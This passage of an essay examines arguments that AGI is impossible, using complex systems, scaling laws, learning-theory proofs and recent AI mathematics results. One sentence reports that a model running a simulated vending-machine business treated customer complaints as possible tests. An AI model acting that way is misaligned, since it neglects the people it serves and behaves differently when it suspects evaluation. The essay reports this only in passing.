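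The average over all players is therefore a poor guide to how any one of them will do. But simple arithmetic gives both figures, and anyone with a coin can reproduce the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than the lack of ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

When a system can develop in several different ways, that is less of a problem for a builder than for a forecaster. A newborn baby may grow up speaking Finnish or Tamil, and a forecaster can't work out which from an average over all the babies in the world. Someone building a machine that could learn a language wouldn't need to know which one it would learn, since either would do. If some of her machines got stuck in a useless state, she could build several and keep the ones that worked, provided that good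 ones were not too rare.

### Simplifying systems that have no shortcut

Irreducible systems seem even harder to predict than chaotic ones. Wolfram suggested that they are why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, objected that scientists seldom want every detail. They tested how much leaving out detail helps prediction on the family of patterns that includes Rule 30.

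As in Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule chooses black or white for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld did the following:

1. They grouped the cells into blocks of N.
2. They chose a summary, which gives each block a single colour.
3. They looked for a new rule for the summaries. Running the original rule for N steps and then summarising had to give the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

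They did not allow approximations. The two results had to agree for every possible starting row.

In Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The result looks random. But we can group the cells in threes and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. So a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black three steps earlier. This rule for blocks is very simple, because black regions just shrink from the edges until they are gone. Nobody can use it to find the colour of a particular cell, but it describes exactly what happens to every large black region.

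Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 rules. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes one that models traffic on a single-lane road. A black cell is a car, and it moves forward if the cell in front is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives three kinds of block, which correspond to empty road, moving traffic and a jam. A new rule describes how the blocks change, so someone interested only in jams could follow them without tracking individual cars.

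Some of the other simplifications are much less useful. Rule 110 can run any computer program given a suitable starting row, so no general method can predict its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified it by noticing that the sequence white, black, white, black, white never appears after the start. Their summary marks that sequence and ignores everything else, so the simplified system goes blank after one step and stays blank. This is a correct prediction about an irreducible system, but we learn almost nothing from it. They found a more useful summary of another system that can run any program, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

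The 16 rules they could not simplify include Rule 30. They didn't know whether they had failed for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a much faster method to search every block size up to seven. They found 56 new simplifications, many as trivial as the one for Rule 110, but none for these 16 rules. Nobody has a way to prove that a rule has no simplification at any block size.

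Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every rule has such a summary if the blocks are large enough. For blocks of seven cells, the table that gives a block's next state has about two million entries, all determined by the rule's original eight choices. A table with so little information must have many regularities, which a summary can exploit. Their experiments with randomly chosen rules support this conjecture, but they have not proved it.

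The experiments don't show that brains must have a useful simplification too, because Israeli and Goldenfeld limited their claim to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, and a brain may not be one. They do show that being unable to predict every part of a system doesn't mean being unable to predict anything worth knowing about it. They also count against treating the global-local disconnect that worried Loosemore as all or nothing, since a system can have one at the level of single cells but not at the level of blocks.

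Physicists constantly rely on such summaries. *Prediction* (2010) uses the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer ignores the individual molecules and works with the temperature. She already knows that temperature is the right summary, but finding the right one can be very hard. With blocks of seven cells, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to assign each block one of two colours. Song and Grochow calculated that trying them all, at a thousandth of a second each, would take about 10²⁷ years. Their program did the search on a laptop because it could reject most of the options after checking only part of each.

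### Aircraft and weather forecasts

For over a century, engineers have built machines that depend on turbulence without having a full theory of it. Before their first powered flight in 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright tested some 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. Modern engineers still use scale models. At speeds well below that of sound, air flows the same way around a model and a full-sized wing if speed × size × density ÷ viscosity is the same for both. At the same speed, a one-tenth scale model therefore needs air ten times as dense, so engineers can pressurise the tunnel and measure the lift without calculating the turbulence. They also leave a margin for what they don't know. Aviation rules require a wing to withstand one and a half times the heaviest load its designers expect.

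Aircraft engineers do predict lift, drag and strain quite accurately. But these are a few quantities out of an enormous number, and measurements supply much of what theory can't. The comparison with AGI is weaker on another point, because aircraft engineers agreed long ago on what to measure and AGI developers have not.

Weather forecasting is a harder case because the complex system is what people want to predict. Forecasters have relied on the equations of physics since the 1950s. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) describes how programs that learn from past weather records have become serious competitors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one every day since 25 February 2025, and reported at its launch that it beat the centre's physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. GenCast, a Google DeepMind program that forecasts up to 15 days ahead,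 is about as accurate as the European physics-based system.

Chaos still limits both programs' forecasts. Since 1 July 2025 the European centre has also run a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at once. If it rains in Vienna in 34 of them, the chance of rain is about 67%. Like the figure of 20.5%, this is useful even to someone who can't tell which forecast will be right. The programs also depend on physics indirectly, because physical models helped produce the records they learned from and the estimate of today's weather they start from.

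In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept that weather forecasts work, but call them partial emulations of the weather and say that machines can at best emulate a human mind in the same partial way. That may be true, but a partial emulation of a mind could be much more useful than the comparison suggests. Simulating an accountant adding up a column of figures produces the actual total, even though simulating a storm produces no actual rain. A machine that reproduced only part of a mind would still be an AGI if that part included most of the intellectual tasks people do.

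In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith repeated their warning that the past may be a poor guide to the future. The warning applies to the weather programs, which have to work in a warming climate. Forecasters deal with this by comparing each forecast with what happens. These comparisons don't guarantee that a program will keep working, but forecasters can stop using one whose record gets worse.

### Copying a brain

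Copying a particular brain in software is called whole-brain emulation. Deutsch argues from the universality of computation that some program must be able to do what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle behind this argument is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that anyone simulating a brain from the laws of physics would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and would have to include the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

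They add that nobody can obtain the model and starting state of a complex system, though they do not claim its behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who had both. This makes the obstacle one of measurement and discovery. They still call AGI mathematically impossible, but the halting problem differs in that it would remain unsolvable even for someone who knew everything about the computer. Their position is now closer to the practical impossibility that Rapaport thought they had shown.

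The number of particles doesn't settle the question by itself, since it is only about ten times the number of molecules in the office. The deciding question is whether a brain has something like a temperature, a much shorter description that keeps what thinking depends on. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that it does, because they say intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. They point to intoxication, in which a partial disturbance is enough to impair the brain. This is good evidence that an emulation can't ignore chemistry. But coffee also changes the brain's chemistry, and people who drink it can still do algebra. Thinking depends on some details of the brain and not others, and only research can establish which.

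That research is at an early stage. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that does everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fly's entire brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to those that make the fly extend its mouthparts. The simulation also predicted which neurons in between were needed for feeding, and experiments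 on live flies mostly confirmed these predictions. But the simulation leaves out hunger, hormones, learning and the activity of a resting brain.

Another team, including Janne Lappalainen, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so they adjusted these values by training the network to detect motion. Many of the simulated neurons then responded as real ones had in earlier experiments, although the team hadn't trained the network on recordings from those experiments. So researchers can sometimes fill in unmeasured properties by training a model to do what the brain does.

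Neither model comes close to a whole fly, and a human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's. But *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which Shiu co-wrote, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide are actively dedicated to brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting overlapping fields. The lack of a human emulation is therefore weak evidence that nobody could make one.

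Suppose somebody emulated the brain of a woman called Anna. If her brain is chaotic, the copy would soon be thinking different thoughts from hers. But Anna's own afternoon would also have gone differently if a few molecules in her brain had been elsewhere at noon, and she would still have been Anna, with the same memories, skills and sense of humour. So the copy doesn't have to match what Anna does next, as long as it differs from her no more than she might have differed from herself. An engineer who wanted an AGI rather than a copy of Anna could accept far larger differences.

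Small errors in the starting state are therefore not a serious objection to emulation, but errors in the rules are. In the rule 4x(1 − x), changing the starting number has no effect on the long-run pattern. But changing the 4 to 3.83, an error of about 4%, makes almost every sequence settle into a cycle of three numbers, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. An emulation with slightly wrong connection strengths might similarly fall into a seizure or a stupor. This seems to me a better argument for Landgrebe and Smith than any about forecasting, since a brain has an enormous number of such settings. But a builder would notice a seizure, and could adjust the settings and try again, as the team with the motion detector did.

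Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the open world around it. The simulation would follow only one of the many paths the brain could have taken. That is true, but every human life is also only one such path, and people manage with partial models of the world, as Rapaport argued.

### What remains of the premise

Builders need some way to tell whether a complex system has the properties they want, but they don't need to predict everything it will do. For a wing, they can use a few measurements and a safety margin. For a weather program, they can compare its forecasts with the weather each day. If Landgrebe and Smith's premise means only that builders need such a test, it is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because people can test whether a machine does most of the intellectual tasks they do.

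The premise is stronger where a failure would be too harmful to risk. Nobody can discover by trial and error that a machine would do something disastrous in a situation that has never come up. To rule that out in advance, a builder would need to predict at least the limits of the machine's behaviour, as Wilson argued against Loosemore. If she couldn't, she would have a good reason not to build the machine, but it might still work if she did.

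She would also need a way to find a working design. The Wrights could compare two wings in their wind tunnel and keep the one with more lift, even when they couldn't explain the difference. Deutsch doubts that anyone can compare two half-finished minds this way, and Loosemore thinks a design can improve for years and still be of a type that never becomes intelligent. If either is right, people could fail to build a mind even though they didn't need to predict it.

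## Whether training can find what design cannot

Training a neural network relies on the loss, a number that gets smaller as the network does better. The loss guides changes to the network as measurements of lift guided the Wrights' changes to their wings. A procedure called gradient descent uses the loss to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

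A program with one parameter can show how this works. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in miles by w, and that a two-mile ride cost £6. The loss could be the square of the error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the program predicts £2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so increasing w will reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves w downhill by a fixed fraction of the slope, say a tenth. That makes w 2.6 and the loss 0.64, and the next step makes w 2.92 and the loss about 0.03. w is approaching the correct rate of £3 a mile, which nobody wrote into the program.

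A language model learns in the same way but has far more parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. For each word of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word based on the preceding words. The loss is about 0.7 for a word given a 50% chance and about 4.6 for a word given a 1% chance. Changing the parameters one at a time to see what each one does would take 175 billion runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes together, using about twice the computation of running the network once.

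This largely answers Wilson's objection that nobody could search through enough designs for a mind. His arithmetic applies to someone who has to build each design to find out whether it is better. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would help, so it never has to try most of the alternatives.

Engineers still decide how to connect the network, what data to use and what loss to minimize, but they usually don't know what mechanism results. Neel Nanda and his colleagues worked out one such mechanism in 2023, after training a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles using trigonometry.

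The loss only partly resolves Deutsch's doubt about comparing half-finished minds, because it ranks half-finished language models only by how well they predict text. Training therefore avoids the need to specify a mind only if getting better at prediction, or at another task people can score, also makes a system more generally intelligent.

### Whether training confirms Loosemore

Loosemore wanted researchers to find out by experiment which mechanisms work, and people who train neural networks often do this. In 2015, two Google researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They thought it helped by keeping each layer's inputs steady. Three years later, a group at MIT made those inputs unsteady again after the rescaling, and the networks still trained well. Engineers had been using the technique successfully even though the original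 explanation was apparently wrong.

In 2020, Noam Shazeer at Google tried several versions of one component of language models and found that some worked better than the standard one. He wrote that he could offer no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Developers have since used one of these versions in many large models.

These cases support Loosemore's view that people often can't deduce a good mechanism from the behaviour they want, but they count against his stronger claim that there is no relationship between what a missing mechanism must do and what it looks like. If that were true of a network's parameters, nobody could use the effect of a small change to choose the next one, and gradient descent would not work. Researchers can also remove a component, retrain the network and see how much worse the loss gets.

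They have ignored the rest of his advice. He wanted them to stay close to human psychology and compare many designs for a whole mind. Most developers instead got a small system working, then enlarged and adjusted it, the method he expected to fail.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues reported that the loss of a language model falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training text or the computing they use. With enough text, making a model ten times larger cut the loss by about 16%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

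L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and the text were, because nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will write next.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same amount of computing, it gives a better loss of 1.94. The team trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Other researchers refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, but kept its form.

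The researchers made this forecast by measuring small models and extending the curve, much as the Wrights tested small wings. Nobody derived the formula from the rules that a network's parts follow, so Loosemore's global-local disconnect didn't prevent the forecast.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

A developer can't work out from a forecast of a model's loss what the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums with three-digit numbers right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did noticeably better. Wei and his colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

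Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gives a correct answer about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement on the digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its sums, the improvement looked much smoother.

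A sudden rise in a score doesn't have to reflect a sudden change in the model. But someone paying a bill needs every digit to be correct, so the rise still matters to the user. To predict such a rise, a forecaster also has to know which smaller steps to measure. Correct digits are easy to count in a sum, but it is much less clear what to count in a half-finished proof that turns out to depend on a bad idea.

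### The trend in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks overall progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the tests differ in difficulty and many models have taken several of them, the index can compare models even when the newer ones get nearly everything right on the older tests.

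Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by only 6 points a year.

Epoch also calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. For mid-November 2026, the range was about 164 to 174, with the trend line at 168. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 that month, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That was well above the trend line but within the range. One result can't show that the range is accurate, but this one could have contradicted the forecast Epoch had published.

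Such forecasts are less reliable when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and developers focused more on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Extending Epoch's line for the older kind of model to August 2025 gives an expected best score of about 138, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

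### Why an average does not forecast an ability

Two models can have nearly the same index score but very different abilities. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page comparing several models, lists index scores of 151 for GPT-5 Pro and 152 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5 Pro solved 48% of a set of chess puzzles, while Opus 4.5 solved 14%. GPT-5 Pro also scored 20% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, compared with 5% for Opus 4.5.

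A single ability can also change much faster than the average. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on those problems in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later. The index rose by only about 12 points between the two models.

The index allows for this. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each test that gives the expected score for a model at each level of the index. Where the curve is steep, a gain of a few points on the index can take a model from failing most questions to answering most of them. Once enough models have taken a test, forecasters can use its curve to estimate how a stronger model will do. But a test of an ability that no model has yet shown has no such curve, because all scores so far are close to zero.

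An individual model may do better or worse than a curve predicts. Fable 5.2 had the highest index score yet, but it scored 85.6% on the programming test ProgramBench, while Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 91.2%. It also did poorly at running a simulated vending-machine business, where it treated customers' complaints as possible tests. But Anthropic reported that it had become much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

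The index also has no mark for human-level intelligence, so extending the line doesn't give a date for AGI. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post, tries to add human levels by splitting the index into four abilities. By its estimate, models have already passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the post says this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. Human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence", and if the trend continues, models will overtake the best groups in 2027 and 2028. But four of the analysis's ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifts these dates by a few months to years.

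### Whether research went in circles

Loosemore predicted in 2008 that researchers who ignored him would keep abandoning one approach for another and would never combine their narrow successes. The record since then doesn't fit his prediction well. Developers have spent years improving one type of network, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 173 for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A single model now translates, writes programs and solves mathematics problems, tasks that used to require separate systems.

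Researchers made progress with the method Loosemore had warned them about, which weakens the possible defense that his prediction doesn't apply because they turned to experiment after all.

A better defence is that the stall hasn't come yet. Loosemore wrote on SL4 that people with the wrong idea of a mind could go on refining it "for centuries". The slower progress before reasoning models gives this some support. If developers had not found a new training method, the old approach might by now look like one of his dead ends. However, they built the first reasoning models on top of existing language models, so they weren't starting again.

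His prediction could still come true if progress stopped well short of AGI and nobody could find out why. The progress so far is evidence against it, but the prediction has no deadline, so no number of years of progress can refute it.

### A proof that training must fail

The psychologist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim that training can't produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), they say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys".

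They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in idealised conditions. She can collect examples of situations and what people did in them, and she has to find a program that behaves like a person. In outline, the problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

1. Ingenia has a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs.
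2. She has to find a program no longer than some limit K.
3. In a new situation, the program must choose a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than a random guess would.

The last requirement is very easy to meet. If there are 20 possible behaviours and five are human-like, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so a success rate of 26% might be enough. Ingenia's learning method is even allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

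Their "Ingenia theorem" is that this problem is intractable, which roughly means that the number of steps needed grows impractically fast as the descriptions of situations get longer. For a situation described in 100 bits, a method that takes n² steps for n bits needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The proof depends on the widely held but unproved belief that no fast method exists for a large family of hard problems.

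Van Rooij and her colleagues reason from another problem in this family, Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody has a supply of examples, each consisting of a string of bits x and a single bit y. Either some short, efficient program can predict y from x every time, or no short program can do much better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true, and the mathematician Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is hard. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

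1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as what a person did.
3. If a perfect short program exists, her method has a fair chance of finding a short program that beats guessing. She can run it several times and check what it finds on new examples.
4. If no short program beats guessing by much, nothing she finds will pass the check.
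5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If nobody can do that, she can't have such a method.

The proof is about how long it takes to find a program, so it doesn't depend on minds being complex systems. The program itself may be orderly. A good cipher is a short program that runs reliably, but nobody can work out its secret key from examples in a reasonable time. A complex system, meanwhile, can be easy to learn. The rule 4x(1 − x) produces chaos, yet anyone who knows that it is quadratic can find it from three exact examples.

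### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that the method will also work on examples that may have nothing to do with people. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, even when a short program would fit them. Computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn.

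Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary source of data need not have. A record of people's chess games, for instance, contains almost only legal moves, which rules out most of the sequences somebody could write down. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling one particular puzzle hard because the general class of puzzles is hard.

He adds that the same proof would apply to recognising pictures. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took the place of "human behaviour", the proof would show that no program can practically learn to label the photographs. Programs have done this well since 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones.

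The first successful programs for ImageNet had a helpful assumption built into their structure, that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical learning methods always make some assumptions, so a proof that training must fail would have to show that none of them helps enough.

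One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, so human behaviour contains examples that no method can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this. If the data include their written working, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, the machine can't predict the message, but that failure is uninteresting because another person without the key couldn't predict it either.

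Existing language models also create a difficulty for the theorem. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a random guess among its roughly 32,000 tokens would be right 0.003% of the time. Writing is human behaviour, so if the theorem covers learning to write, these models have already done noticeably better than chance at something that is intractable according to the theorem. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argued that when a formal description of a human ability turns out to be intractable, psychologists should revise the description, because saying that people use shortcuts doesn't solve the problem. Similar advice seems to apply here. If machines learn part of what people do, the formal problem may be a poor description of what they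 have to learn.

Van Rooij maintains her position in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she and Olivia Guest cite the 2024 theorem again and argue that AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition in the foreseeable future. They emphasise that people can handle an unbounded range of situations. This is a fair answer to the example of language models, since a theorem about how work grows with the length of a situation doesn't imply that every short case is hard. But people also deal only with situations of limited length, so even if Guerzhoy's objection were wrong, the theorem wouldn't show that a machine must fail at those.

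Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that training will succeed. Nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he accepts that people may never discover inductive biases good enough to produce an AGI.

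## Whether machines have done creative work

Nobody has proved that training can or cannot produce a creative machine, so the remaining evidence is what machines have done. The best of it comes from mathematics, where people can check a result without trusting whoever produced it.

### Searches with an automatic score

In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that hardly any professional would have considered. Google DeepMind had given AlphaGo the rules of Go, trained it on about 30 million positions from people's games, and had it practise extensively against itself. Its network for predicting human moves gave this one a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Go is a finite game, as Bringsjord objects, but that doesn't make the move less new or useful. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and his colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals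 had made between 1950 and 2021, and found that people's moves became better and more novel after programs like AlphaGo appeared.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in December 2023, searched for programs instead of moves. One of its problems resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest possible collection without a set has 20 cards. Mathematicians also ask how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496.

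The researchers gave FunSearch a program that builds a collection card by card, but left out the rule that decides which card to try next. A language model wrote that rule. FunSearch ran each version of the program, scored it by the size of the collection, and gave the model some of the better versions to use in writing another. One of the model's rules produced a collection of 512 cards.

AlphaEvolve (2025) worked similarly, except that Gemini models could change much larger pieces of a program. Its makers at Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and the school method takes 64.

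People wrote the scoring method for all three systems, so Deutsch would presumably group them with the chess programs. But nothing the researchers supplied contained the 512-card collection, because nobody had found one before.

### Erdős's problems under fixed conditions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and people now often try AI models on them. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten that nobody had solved before. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had only found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them "open" because he didn't know of a solution.

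In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove it and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. But we can't infer from one success how often a model succeeds. Terence Tao, another mathematician, has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much people helped.

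Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to address these complaints. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the open problems on his site, each of which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

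GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it settled five in all:

| Problem | The conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every selection from n whole numbers has a different total, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
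| 74 | A network can be as close as anyone likes to needing two colours and still need infinitely many | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The number of primes that divide the sums of pairs from n whole numbers grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching pattern of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, avoiding some two-colourable pattern limits a network of n points to about n^α links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

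Erdős called problem 1, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how light the heaviest of n whole-number weights can be if every selection of them has a different total. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams meet this condition, and the heaviest is half of 2⁴. Weights of 3, 5, 6 and 7 grams also meet it, and the heaviest is slightly lighter. For large n, mathematicians had got the heaviest down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought there was some percentage that nobody could get below, but GPT-6 Astra proved that the heaviest can be brought below any positive percentage of 2ⁿ if there are enough weights.

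Problem 548, which Erdős and Vera Sós posed in 1962, is easiest to picture as a party. If the guests have more than k − 2 friends there on average, the conjecture is that every possible pattern of friendships among k people that branches without forming loops occurs somewhere in the room. With more than two friends each on average, for instance, there must be four guests who form a chain. The proof goes roughly like this:

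1. Line up all n guests and mark one who is a friend of the first person in line. If there are m friendships, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this.
2. If some branching pattern of k people never occurs, another argument shows that there are at most (k − 2)n! ways.
3. So 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, which means that 2m/n is at most k − 2.
4. But 2m/n is the average number of friends. So if the average is higher than k − 2, the pattern must occur.

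Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It also shows why they are cautious about novelty. A problem can stay open for 60 years because people overlooked a fairly simple argument, and experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones.

The additional successes were expensive, since all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. The scores may understate what the model can do, because a proof that is easy to write in ordinary language can be very hard to write in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the disproof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

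Bloom estimated in August that AI had solved only about three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. If all the results hold up, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

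OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, as Leech and his co-authors point out, so outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained.

According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said that 300 of the 719 manuscripts it had not withdrawn, about 42%, had a formal proof of their main result in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. The rest depend on people to check them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in the other two. It also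 reworked 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

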